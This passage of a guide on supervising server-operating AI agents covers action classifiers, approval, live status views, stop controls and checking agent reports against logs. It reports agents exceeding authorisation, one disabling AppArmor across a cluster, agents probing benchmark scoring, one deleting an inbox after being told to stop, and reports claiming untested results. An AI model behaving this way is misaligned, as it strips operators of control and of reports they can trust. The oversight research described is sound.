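| Auto-review, synthetic and real actions (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% of synthetic "overeager" cases | At most 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
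| Auto mode, ambiguous requests (BestHub) | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

The 52 real cases were "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. They are the most realistic cases in the table, but there are so few that the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), the model treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

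The stress test focused on that weakness by placing authorised and unauthorised targets side by side and leaving the request vague, so its 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Part of the gap also comes from actions that never reached the model. Among the 160 that did, the model missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. The tasks included restarting services and cleaning up files, and a request like "free some space on db-2" is just as vague, so the 81% figure is probably more relevant to someone who operates servers.

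In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the model did far better than the 1,053 paid testers, who caught only 13.6% of the commands. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include deletions on db-2.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a classifier with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) counted 355,942 actions in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions, of which 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands. Assume that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Both rates are invented for the example:

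correct alerts = 0.95 × 1,148 ≈ 1,091

false alerts = 0.02 × (355,942 − 1,148) ≈ 7,096

share of alerts that are correct = 1,091 ÷ (1,091 + 7,096) ≈ 13%

The operator would receive about 8,190 alerts, roughly seven in eight of them false, and would get no alert for 57 irreversible commands. Catching every irreversible command would raise the share of correct alerts only to 14%. For half the alerts to be correct at the same catch rate, the rate of false flags would have to fall from 2% to about 0.3%, close to the share of commands that are irreversible.

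Removing harmless actions before they reach the classifier also helps. If fixed rules cleared 90% of them, the same classifier would raise about 710 false alerts, and 61% of its alerts would be correct. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since the remaining actions would be harder to judge and the 2% false positive rate would probably rise. OpenAI's sandbox filters actions this way. In an internal snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

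How much a false alarm matters depends on who has to deal with it. When one blocks an agent's action, the agent can often try another route, and the operator loses little. If every alert goes to a person, a 13% false-alarm rate is poor.

The corpus shows how rare such commands are, but it is weaker evidence about harm, because the pattern matches a recursive delete of a temporary folder and may miss a script that drops a database table. The sessions also come from developers working in their own code repositories, so an agent that cleans up servers could run a much higher share of irreversible commands.

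### Keeping the agent from judging itself

The agent should not be the only judge of its actions. Trębacz and colleagues note that an agent optimised to complete a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. They use a separate agent with a narrower job, which is to decide whether an action should run.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with an alternative called YoloFS, which runs each command on a staged copy of the files, shows the agent what changed and relies on it to undo any damage before a person reviews the result. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs. Of the 36 runs in which it never did so, 33 ended in harm. In Caper, a model separate from the agent received comparable evidence and made its decision before the changes became permanent. Caper's rate of harm was 7.8%, compared with 35.3% for YoloFS.

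A separate judge can still be persuaded by the agent's arguments. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's messages and tool output before auto mode's model sees the session, leaving the user's messages and the tool calls. When Anthropic put the removed text back, the model was worse at judging overeager actions. On db-2, the agent wrote that "nothing uses them any more" about the debug logs while reportd still had one open. The operator should be able to read that reason, but it shouldn't lower the action's harm class.

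Because auto mode's model doesn't see tool output, it can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a query from one it made up. A harness can recover some of that information by checking the target itself and passing the result to the judge. Claude Code now does this with the state of a repository before commands that could discard unsaved work.

### Showing the class and its source

The operator's display should show the class together with the rule or reason behind it and any override. For the deletion on db-2, an entry could look like this:

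```
act-0017   rm -v -- /var/log/reportd/debug.log.*     db-2
class      irreversible change
because    harness rule "file-delete", version 4
override   none
status     waiting for j.ortiz
```

An operator who sees only a red label can't tell whether the classification is correct. If the display also names the rule behind the label, the operator can correct that rule. For example, if "file-delete" keeps stopping the removal of temporary files, the operator can narrow it instead of ignoring every red label. When a model chose the class, the display should show that and include the model's reason, since the model might classify the same call differently next time.

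Each override needs a record of the action's original class, who changed it, why, and for how long. Codex lets a user approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. If the operator of db-2 allowed `find … -delete` for a session because /srv/scratch held only temporary files, the same permission could cover a later call on a directory of backups. The display should mark that later call as allowed by an override, not as low-risk.

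### Seven risk categories and two kinds of check

Reversibility, breadth and sensitivity describe any action, but an operator also needs to know what sort of damage to look for on a server. InfraBench uses seven categories:

- destructive file-system operations
- operations on disks, RAID arrays and logical volumes
- network disruption
- bypasses of safety or privilege controls
- unsafe restarts
- interference with other services
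- probing of the software that scores the test

The last is specific to benchmarks, although an operator might use a similar category for an agent that inspects or alters its own monitoring.

Gao and colleagues had a model review the recorded actions after the runs ended. They had logs for 515 trials, containing 16,511 commands. The model flagged 27 commands (0.16%) in 16 trials: 22 for probing, three for destructive file operations and two for bypassing safety controls. In one case, an agent disabled AppArmor, a Linux security system, across a seven-node storage cluster because a single AppArmor profile was in the way.

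The 0.16% is not a rate of dangerous behaviour, because Gao and colleagues kept the positive findings but no complete record of the negative ones. An unflagged action may be one that nobody reviewed. Log coverage also varied, from all 36 trials for some agents to a single trial for one.

The benchmark also checked the state of each system afterwards. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked, 80.9% of those on whether it would last, and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up after themselves, though the cleanup checks came from only two tasks. In one task, some agents fixed a trust problem between servers but left another server unreachable.

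Gao and colleagues conclude that action traces and state checks expose different risks. A test of the storage cluster could pass with AppArmor disabled, so an operator would need the trace to find the shortcut. In the server repair, each command may have looked reasonable, and the damage shows up only when the other server is tested.

### Tying authority to evidence

So far each action has had a class of its own. Network-operations systems also grade the agent, and change its grade as evidence accumulates. In Malik's Azure system an agent moves through five levels:

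| Level | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Suggest actions for a person to carry out |
| 1 | Act after a person approves |
| 2 | Act alone, with a person reviewing afterwards |
| 3 | Act without human involvement in approved categories |
| 4 | Refine its own procedures from the results |

To move up a level, the agent needs sustained good results on its success rate, speed, unnecessary or wrong actions, rollbacks and human overrides. If it fails too often on one kind of incident, the system automatically lowers its level for that kind. Before any repair, the system estimates which services and customers a failure would affect, and passes the decision to a person if there are too many.

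In *From Reactive to Autonomous*, Malik (2026) warns of "authority creep", in which a system gradually acts beyond the scope anyone has validated. Malik proposes the share of actions that software can roll back as one measure of readiness for more autonomy. The paper reports that agents resolved 96.6% of qualifying incidents without human help and caused no serious incidents. Malik works on the network studied, and the results are the company's own.

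Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, write each level k of authority as

A_k = (R_k, W_k, G_k)

where R_k is the set of tools for reading, W_k the set of tools for making changes, and G_k the checks that the agent can't bypass. At one level on db-2, R_k might contain the disk listing, W_k the restart of reportd, and G_k a person's approval and a test that the service came back. Their proposed "assurance contract" adds the evidence required at each level, limits on execution, and duties for rollback and audit. They find that the evidence is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose, and becomes much less complete as agents come closer to making changes.

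Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from 22 systems in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*. Fourteen only advised people, and six could investigate but change nothing. The other two could make changes within tight limits, but neither had a controlled comparison showing better outcomes in production. Zhao and colleagues grade evidence from E0, an untested idea, to E4, a controlled comparison showing such an improvement. Deployment alone earns E3 because it shows that people use a system but doesn't show that the system improves anything.

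The operator of db-2 can apply the same principle to the agent's record. Suppose the agent has restarted reportd 50 times with approval and without a failure. If the true failure rate were 6%, 50 successes in a row would still occur about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the operator can't rule out a rate of nearly 6%. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 successes in a row under similar conditions. An agent might restart a service that many times, but it is unlikely to perform that many deletions on a production database server, and a good record with restarts is no evidence about deletions.

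## Showing the operator what is running now

A live status view shows operators what the agent is doing, how risky the action is and whether they need to make a decision. The view uses the same action records as the audit trail, but has to show them before they are complete. At 14:06:11, for example, the record of the deletion on db-2 had a start time but no outcome.

### Seven states for an action

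The harness can give each action one of seven states and record the time of every change.

| State | Meaning | Example on db-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed | The model has returned a call that the harness hasn't classified yet | The agent asks to restart reportd |
| Awaiting approval | The harness holds the call until a person decides | The operator reads the restart command |
| Running | The harness has written a "started" record and sent the command | reportd stops and starts again |
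| Checking | The command has ended and the harness is measuring the target | Is reportd running? How full is the disk? |
| Succeeded | The target matches the expected values | reportd is running and the disk is 71% full |
| Failed | The target doesn't match the expected values | reportd didn't come back |
| Outcome unknown | Nobody can yet say whether the command took effect | The connection dropped during the restart |

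A call that a rule or a person refuses, such as act-0016, ends as "blocked" and never runs.

"Outcome unknown" needs its own state because a harness that treats it as a failure may retry the action. Repeating a restart interrupts reportd's users a second time. Repeating a deletion is riskier, because if reportd has started a new set of log files in the meantime, `debug.log.*` matches files nobody has reviewed.

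The harness saves the "started" record before it sends the command, so if it crashes before recording the end, only the "started" record remains. The command may have finished or may never have run, so when the harness restarts, it should mark the action as unknown and measure the target.

### Heartbeats and the five-second deletion

The status view also has to distinguish an agent that is running but producing no output from one that has stopped. The usual method is a heartbeat, a short signal that the harness sends at fixed intervals, for example every 10 seconds. If 30 seconds pass without one, the view marks the agent as silent and changes any running action to "outcome unknown". The action keeps that state until someone checks the target, even if the heartbeats resume.

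The heartbeat should come from the harness, because a model can take 30 seconds to respond when nothing is wrong. However, a heartbeat shows only that the harness is running. A file copy can hang on a faulty disk while the heartbeats continue, so long actions also need a time limit and a measure of progress, such as the number of bytes copied. The screen should also show when it last updated, since a browser tab that has lost its connection looks much like one showing an idle agent.

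Suppose the connection fails just as the agent begins a five-second deletion. The last heartbeat arrived up to 10 seconds earlier, so the warning appears 20 to 30 seconds after the deletion began. By then the files have been gone for 15 to 25 seconds.

A shorter limit doesn't help much. With a heartbeat every second and a warning after three seconds of silence, the operator would have two or three seconds to notice the warning, decide, and send a stop command over a connection that has just failed. A shorter limit would also cause more false warnings. If the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random, the chance of losing three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. An agent that sends 86,400 heartbeats a day would cause about 0.09 false warnings a day, and 100 agents would cause about nine. At ten-second intervals, 100 agents would cause about one. Real networks tend to lose heartbeats in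 bursts, so the true numbers would be higher.

Even with a perfect connection, an operator can interrupt an action only if

duration of the action > time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect

The recorded deletion on db-2 took 1.7 seconds, too short for anyone to interrupt. Copying the 125 GB log to another disk at 200 MB per second would take more than ten minutes, long enough to interrupt. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may act in rapid succession when no person is in the loop, so an agent can also take several harmful actions before anyone reacts to the first. Protecting against a fast deletion means requiring approval, keeping a backup or withholding the permission beforehand.

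Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* argues that limits on what agents can do work only for failures that someone has predicted, so operators need monitoring to catch the others. On db-2, a rule can hold every deletion. A rule is less likely to exist for an agent that spends 20 minutes compressing old logs and slows the database down, but an operator could see this on a live view and stop the agent.

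### One screen for db-2

After the deletion on db-2, the agent asked to restart reportd, which still had the larger file open. The operator's screen at that moment could look like this:

```
db-2 (production)      run-0412      requested by j.ortiz
"Free some space on db-2"
harness signal 3 s ago            screen updated 14:07:32 UTC
-------------------------------------------------------------
NOW       awaiting approval for 41 s
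action    act-0018   systemctl restart reportd
target    service reportd on db-2; 9 users connected
class     reversible change; held because it interrupts users
            (rule "service-restart", version 2)
reason    agent: "reportd still has debug.log.1 open."
assumes   nobody needs a report in the next minute
          [Approve this command]   [Refuse]   [Ask the agent]
-------------------------------------------------------------
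EARLIER   act-0017   rm, 2 files   irreversible   FAILED
            both files gone; disk still 96% full
          act-0016   rm -r /var/log/reportd       BLOCKED
          15 read-only calls, all succeeded       [show]
-------------------------------------------------------------
[STOP]    blocks new actions; no command is running on db-2
```

The screen shows the deletion as failed because it freed no disk space, even though `rm` returned 0. An operator could take "failed" to mean that the files are still there, so the entry also lists what changed. The screen labels the reason as the agent's own words.

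The screen puts everything about the current action in one column. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 study of manipulative website designs, had people supervise agents through a split screen like those in many agent products, with the agent's written plan in one panel and its live actions in the other. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the panels, and they often missed actions because the page changed too quickly.

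*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists five practical controls for a running agent: a preview of the plan, confirmation of risky steps, a way to pause or take over, an explanation of each action, and a preference for reversible actions. The preview is useful mostly before the run. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants' ability to correct the remaining ones didn't improve to the same degree. Whether participants stepped in also depended on whether they recognised that a moment called for judgement. Labelling the restart "9 users connected" would help an operator recognise such a moment more than a red label would.

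### What a stop leaves behind

The stop control has to act on the harness rather than the model. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction to stop was only more text for the model. A working stop control makes the harness block every further call, whatever the model returns.

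Refusing new calls doesn't settle what happens to a command that has already begun.

| Command in progress | What an immediate stop leaves | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `rm` on 1,000 files | Some files gone for good, the rest untouched | Stop at once and list what remains |
| `mv` of a large log to another disk | An incomplete copy, with the original still in place | Stop, confirm that the original is intact, then remove the copy |
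| `systemctl restart reportd` | Often a completed restart, because the system's service manager carries on by itself | Let it finish and check that reportd is running |
| A change inside a database transaction | No change, once the database has undone the unfinished transaction | Stop and confirm that the database undid it |

One button can still cover all of these cases if the harness follows a fixed order:

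1. It refuses new calls and withdraws any requests for approval.
2. It cancels the current command or lets it finish, depending on the type of command.
3. If the harness doesn't confirm the stop within a few seconds, a separate system blocks the agent's account on db-2 and closes its open sessions.
4. Someone measures the target, and the result goes into the action record.

The screen should show "stopping", not "stopped", until the third step is complete. Ending the harness process isn't enough, because a command on db-2 can keep running after the connection that started it closes.

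The operator also has to decide how to resume. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) described attempts to redirect an agent mid-task as inefficient and unreliable. One instead stops the agent, updates the prompt and starts again. This is fairly easy with code, since version control can restore the files. On db-2, a new run would start with two files already gone and perhaps half a copy on another disk, so its prompt should include the list of what the first run changed.

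### Forty agents on one screen

If 40 agents each take an action every 15 seconds, a chronological list grows by 160 lines a minute, too fast for anyone to read. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests organising actions by goals and sub-goals instead. The run on db-2 would then take up three lines: find large files, delete debug logs, restart reportd.

Several kinds of entry can safely disappear behind a count:

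- read-only calls that succeeded and touched nothing sensitive
- the same reversible step on many servers, if every check passed
- agents with recent heartbeats and nothing waiting
- the agent's explanations of finished steps

Others should stay visible one by one, with their targets, however many agents are running:

- irreversible changes, whether they are waiting, running or finished
- requests that need a decision, with the time each has waited
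- silent agents and actions whose outcome is unknown
- failed checks and blocked attempts
- actions that ran only because of an override
- stops that the harness hasn't confirmed
- new runbooks, scripts or memory entries

The harness should compute a summary such as "37 agents normal" from the action states. If the summary comes from a model's account of the runs instead, it could sound reassuring while omitting an action whose outcome is unknown.

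Grouping reduces how much the operator has to read but not how many decisions they have to make. A person who takes 30 seconds over each request can handle 120 an hour. If 40 agents each ask four times an hour, 160 requests arrive and the queue grows by 40 every hour. The operator needs fewer requests or more reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats approval as a limited resource for this reason, and notes that a single reviewer can't serve a whole fleet of agents.

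### Three studies of what reviewers miss

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a person who can see every step an agent takes will notice the wrong ones. It did this in three studies, mostly at Microsoft Research, with 12 employees of a large technology company in each. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, an interface that lists each step with summaries and screenshots, shows the browser live, and lets the user edit the plan or take over.

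In the first study, participants ran three web tasks at once. The person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare ticket prices for an aquarium. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people spotted this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

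The second study compared three kinds of summary for finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A citation design gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a check box for each requirement.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
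| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart mostly showed the process, which may be why it did worst. But each design was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference could come from easier questions. The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 wrong answers caught out of 23, so the best and worst designs differed by only six judgements. The specification also took longest, and some participants found it hard to follow without an account of what happened during the run.

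For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace, so clicking a requirement led to the step and screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants judged finished answers with this interface and with the existing one. Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

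| Measure | Existing trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time per answer, errors found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People seem to have found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, although the interval for that difference includes zero, and they don't seem to have found more of them. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the small gain in accuracy came from accepting two right answers they had rejected with the old one. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right if they were using the new interface.

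The green check marks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. On db-2, a harness can avoid this by checking disk usage itself before it ticks "disk below 75%". The "assumes" line on the operator's screen also comes from this design, and participants in the second study praised the assumptions highly. However, all three studies concern questions about websites, and the last two used finished runs, so they are only indirect evidence about someone watching a live server.

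### How people supervise agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that, outside the laboratory, few monitored an agent while it ran. When they did look at the log, they skimmed it, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. When they reviewed the work afterwards, they assumed the agent had done what its plan described, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and spot-checked the rest by eye.

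Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and the interviews are more than a year old, so the habits may not be typical of people who run servers today. An operator on db-2 also has less room for the same shortcuts, because a developer can reject bad code after the agent writes it, but reviewing a deletion afterward is too late to prevent it.

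Attention can also fade within a single task. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use the coding agent Cline for one task. All four began attentively. Once the agent was running and text filled the screen, two looked elsewhere in the room, and one made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none could correctly say how many functions the script contained. The study illustrates the problem, but with four people, one task and no comparison group, it can't show how common the problem is.

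Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, provide stronger evidence. They had 36 people each work on six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that the visible checks caught in two, and contained an error that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions.

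Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, but skill in the programming language did. Beginners fixed 17% of the errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The clearest difference in behaviour was that people spent longer on tasks where they resolved the error (10.8 minutes) than on those where they didn't (5.8 minutes). They also typed for a smaller share of the time on the tasks they resolved, perhaps because they were reading, so an operator's clicks are a poor measure of attention.

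Participants were more careful after a visible failure, but apparently not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent errors in the task right after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Although the numbers are small, the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. Because errors can be silent, the word "succeeded" could mislead the operator about db-2. If the harness checked only that the files were gone, the operator needs to see "files gone; disk not checked".

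### Older lessons from automation

Human-factors researchers studied the same difficulty long before language models existed. Bainbridge's 1983 article "Ironies of automation", as Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, observed that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need when the automation fails. Later research found that people monitor reliable automation less, and that high levels of automation leave them less able to understand the system or intervene. Coding agents may have a similar effect. In the online experiment *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an agent improved people's accuracy on an initial task but harmed their understanding of the code, and they did no better when they had to extend it.

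A central idea in this research is situation awareness, which *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) traces to work by Endsley in 1995. It means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. An operator on db-2 might perceive that the agent wants to restart reportd, understand that the disk can't gain space until reportd restarts, and anticipate that nine people will lose their connection. A list of commands mainly helps the operator perceive what is happening. The fields for the reason, the result of the last check and the connected users give some help with understanding and anticipating.

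Showing the operator more information doesn't always help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that extensive earlier research found that explaining an AI system's behaviour often fails to improve people's understanding or decisions. Their own participants felt overwhelmed by the full list of steps, but a summary could hide the step that went wrong. The participants wanted an overview from which they could open the details. That layout is sensible for db-2 too, although the operator must still decide when to open the details.

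Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less, or more slowly, when most alarms need no action. The classifier in the earlier example, with seven false alerts in every eight, could easily cause it. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, warns that badly calibrated monitoring of agents may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer whose reliability falls as requests pile up. Beyond some point, sending the reviewer more actions makes the system less safe, and an attacker could exploit this by flooding the queue. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the fatigue curve is simulated and the test used 125 actions labelled by models instead of people, so it doesn't show how many requests a real operator can handle.

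### Should a person approve every action?

Unlike a live view, approval before each action works on fast commands, because even a 1.7-second deletion can't begin until someone agrees. It also leaves a record of who decided on each action and when, which a rule such as "no deletion without prior approval" requires.

Yan measured how well people use that power. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model passed on to them. A third group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

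| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total decision time, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Requiring participants to review every action blocked the most unrequested actions and took only about 20 seconds longer than the model's review. But participants still let 40% of the unrequested actions through, and 12 of 34 approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Not every approval was a mistake. Thirty of the 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have found it helpful.

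The standing rules did worst because they settled few decisions in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the run, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

The main argument against requiring approval for every action is that a run can involve far more than the 18 decisions participants made. They took about eight seconds over each one. At that pace, approving 300 actions would take 40 minutes of uninterrupted attention, most of it spent on commands like `df -h`. People may also stop reading long before the end. The paid testers in Anthropic's test missed most of the planted commands.

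Selective approval depends on choosing the right actions to hold. Yan's model sent all seven unrequested actions for approval, but the reviewers that Anthropic and OpenAI tested missed some dangerous actions, so the middle column is close to a best case. A fixed rule that holds every recognised deletion on a production server is less prone to such misses, and it produces few enough requests for someone to read them. On this evidence, the operator of db-2 does better to approve irreversible and disruptive actions one at a time and see successful read-only calls only as a count.

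The operator can also test whether those approvals still catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and tracking whether the reviewer disagrees with the agent less often over time. On db-2, a colleague could occasionally add a request to delete a directory of backups, with the harness set to block the command even if the operator approves it. If the operator does approve it, the approval step no longer protects the server.

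## Checking the agent's reasons and reports against its actions

Operators rarely watch a whole run, so most of what they know about it comes from the agent's closing message. On db-2, that message could be four sentences that sound complete but are partly false. To find the false parts, the operator has to compare the message with the agent's actions. The operator can also use the agent's original plan to work out where a false claim came from.

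### Three records of one run

For db-2, the plan, the log and the report could look like this:

```
plan     "I'll find the largest files, copy the old debug logs to
         /mnt/archive, delete the originals and check the disk."

log      act-0001 to act-0015   read-only calls
         act-0016   rm -r /var/log/reportd               blocked
         act-0017   rm -v -- /var/log/reportd/debug.log.*
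         act-0018   systemctl restart reportd
         act-0019   save runbook "disk cleanup"

report   "I archived the old debug logs and deleted the originals.
         I restarted reportd, which is running normally. Disk usage
         fell from 96% to 71%. No data was lost."
```

The agent wrote the plan and the report, but the harness wrote the log, adding an entry whenever it executed or blocked a call.

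The agent still writes some of the text in the log, such as its stated reason for a call. If the agent runs `echo "disk check passed"`, the log will correctly contain that output even though nothing checked the disk. Output is evidence of a result only if it comes from a program that measured something.

### A comparison of 5,851 coding sessions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, published in September 2026, compared these three records in 5,851 sessions from 205 code repositories in the SWE-chat corpus. Of these sessions, 82.9% used Claude Code. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected the sessions from developers of public projects who had chosen to log their work with coding agents. The corpus has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions. Baumann and colleagues warn that these developers are early adopters and may not be typical. The developers also mostly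 write code, so the results apply only indirectly to agents that run servers.

Prose and tool calls are hard to compare directly. The researchers therefore converted each record into a sequence of six action types: reading, writing, executing, using the network, orchestrating (for example, updating a task list) and other. A model extracted the steps from the plans and the claims from the closing messages. The researchers then calculated four measures:

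- **Omission** is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to.
- **Recoverability** is how well a model can rebuild the log from the report alone.
- **Divergence** is how far the agent's actions departed from its plan.
- **Repair** is how much more closely the report matches the plan than the log.

The last two use the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. With P for the plan, L for the log and R for the report:

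divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ length of P

repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ length of R − LCS(R, L) ÷ length of R

In a simplified cleanup, the agent plans to inspect the disk (read), copy some logs to an archive (write) and delete the originals (execute). It skips the copy and restarts a service at the end, so the log is read, execute, execute. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If the agent reports that it inspected, archived and deleted, the report matches all three planned steps but only two logged ones, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = +1/3. An accurate report would score 2/3 − 3/3 = −1/3.

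On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the logged actions. The model that tried to rebuild the log scored an average F1 of 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of real actions that were listed.

The median repair score was exactly zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. However, repair rose with divergence, with a Spearman correlation of 0.55 (a measure of how consistently two rankings rise together, from −1 to 1). Agents that followed their plans tended to report what they had done, while agents that abandoned their plans tended to write reports that were closer to the plan.

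Some of this correlation could come from the way the researchers labelled actions. Both formulas include the log, so a mislabelled log can raise both scores at once. In one of the study's examples, searches with `grep` count as "execute" because they ran in a shell. Suppose an agent plans to search some files, does so with `grep` and accurately reports the search. If the plan and report count as "read" and the log as "execute", divergence and repair both equal 1. The effect stayed almost as large when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't correct for wrong labels, so the drift is plausible but its size is uncertain.

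### Why short reports leave so much out

A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report had four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence such as "I updated the twelve configuration files" would count as covering only one of the twelve edits. Four claims could therefore cover at most 4 of the 59 actions, or about 7%. The average coverage was higher, at 9.4%, because some sessions had short logs.

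The F1 score has a similar limit. Suppose a reader lists six actions from a report, all correct, and the log contains 59:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (listed + logged) = 2 × 6 ÷ (6 + 59) ≈ 0.18

A short, fully accurate report can therefore score about as low as the study's average. A low score shows that the report leaves out most of the log, but not that it misleads the reader.

The researchers also counted only the last message of each session as the report. Sessions averaged roughly ten user prompts in the first release of *SWE-chat*, which was about the same size as the release they used. A developer may have read about earlier work in earlier messages, but the researchers still judged the last message against all of those actions.

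*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* acknowledges that a report has to be shorter than a log. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse report is a poor warning that this will happen.

Which actions are missing matters more to an operator than how many. The report on db-2 mentions two of the agent's 19 calls, the deletion and the restart, so omission is 17/19 ≈ 0.89. Fifteen of the 17 missing calls only read something, and hardly anyone would want them in a summary. The other two are the blocked attempt to delete the whole log directory and the saving of the runbook. Counting only blocked attempts and changes would expose that gap, because the report mentions just two of those four calls.

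### "All tests pass"

The researchers also checked how many claims in the reports were supported by the log. They matched claims to actions by fixed rules where they could and used a model for the rest. To test the model, they judged 99 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts.

The model failed the test. Its judgements matched the human ones on only 56% of the claims, and Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model was also biased in the agent's favour, rating 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% in the human judgement.

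*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* therefore draws no conclusion about how often reports contain unsupported claims. The pipeline rated 35.3% of all claims unsupported, but the researchers present that figure only as a description. The hand-checked sample can't give a better estimate because they chose it to cover each type of verdict, not to represent all reports. The omission figure also relies on some of the model's matches, but a lenient model would make reports look more complete than they are.

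The separate step of extracting plans passed its check, with an F1 of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.75 set in advance.

The individual cases show what an unsupported claim looks like:

| Claim in the report | What the log contained | Human judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "All tests pass." | Searches through test files, but no test run | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | Eleven calls that inspected an automated build, but none that created a pull request | Unsupported |
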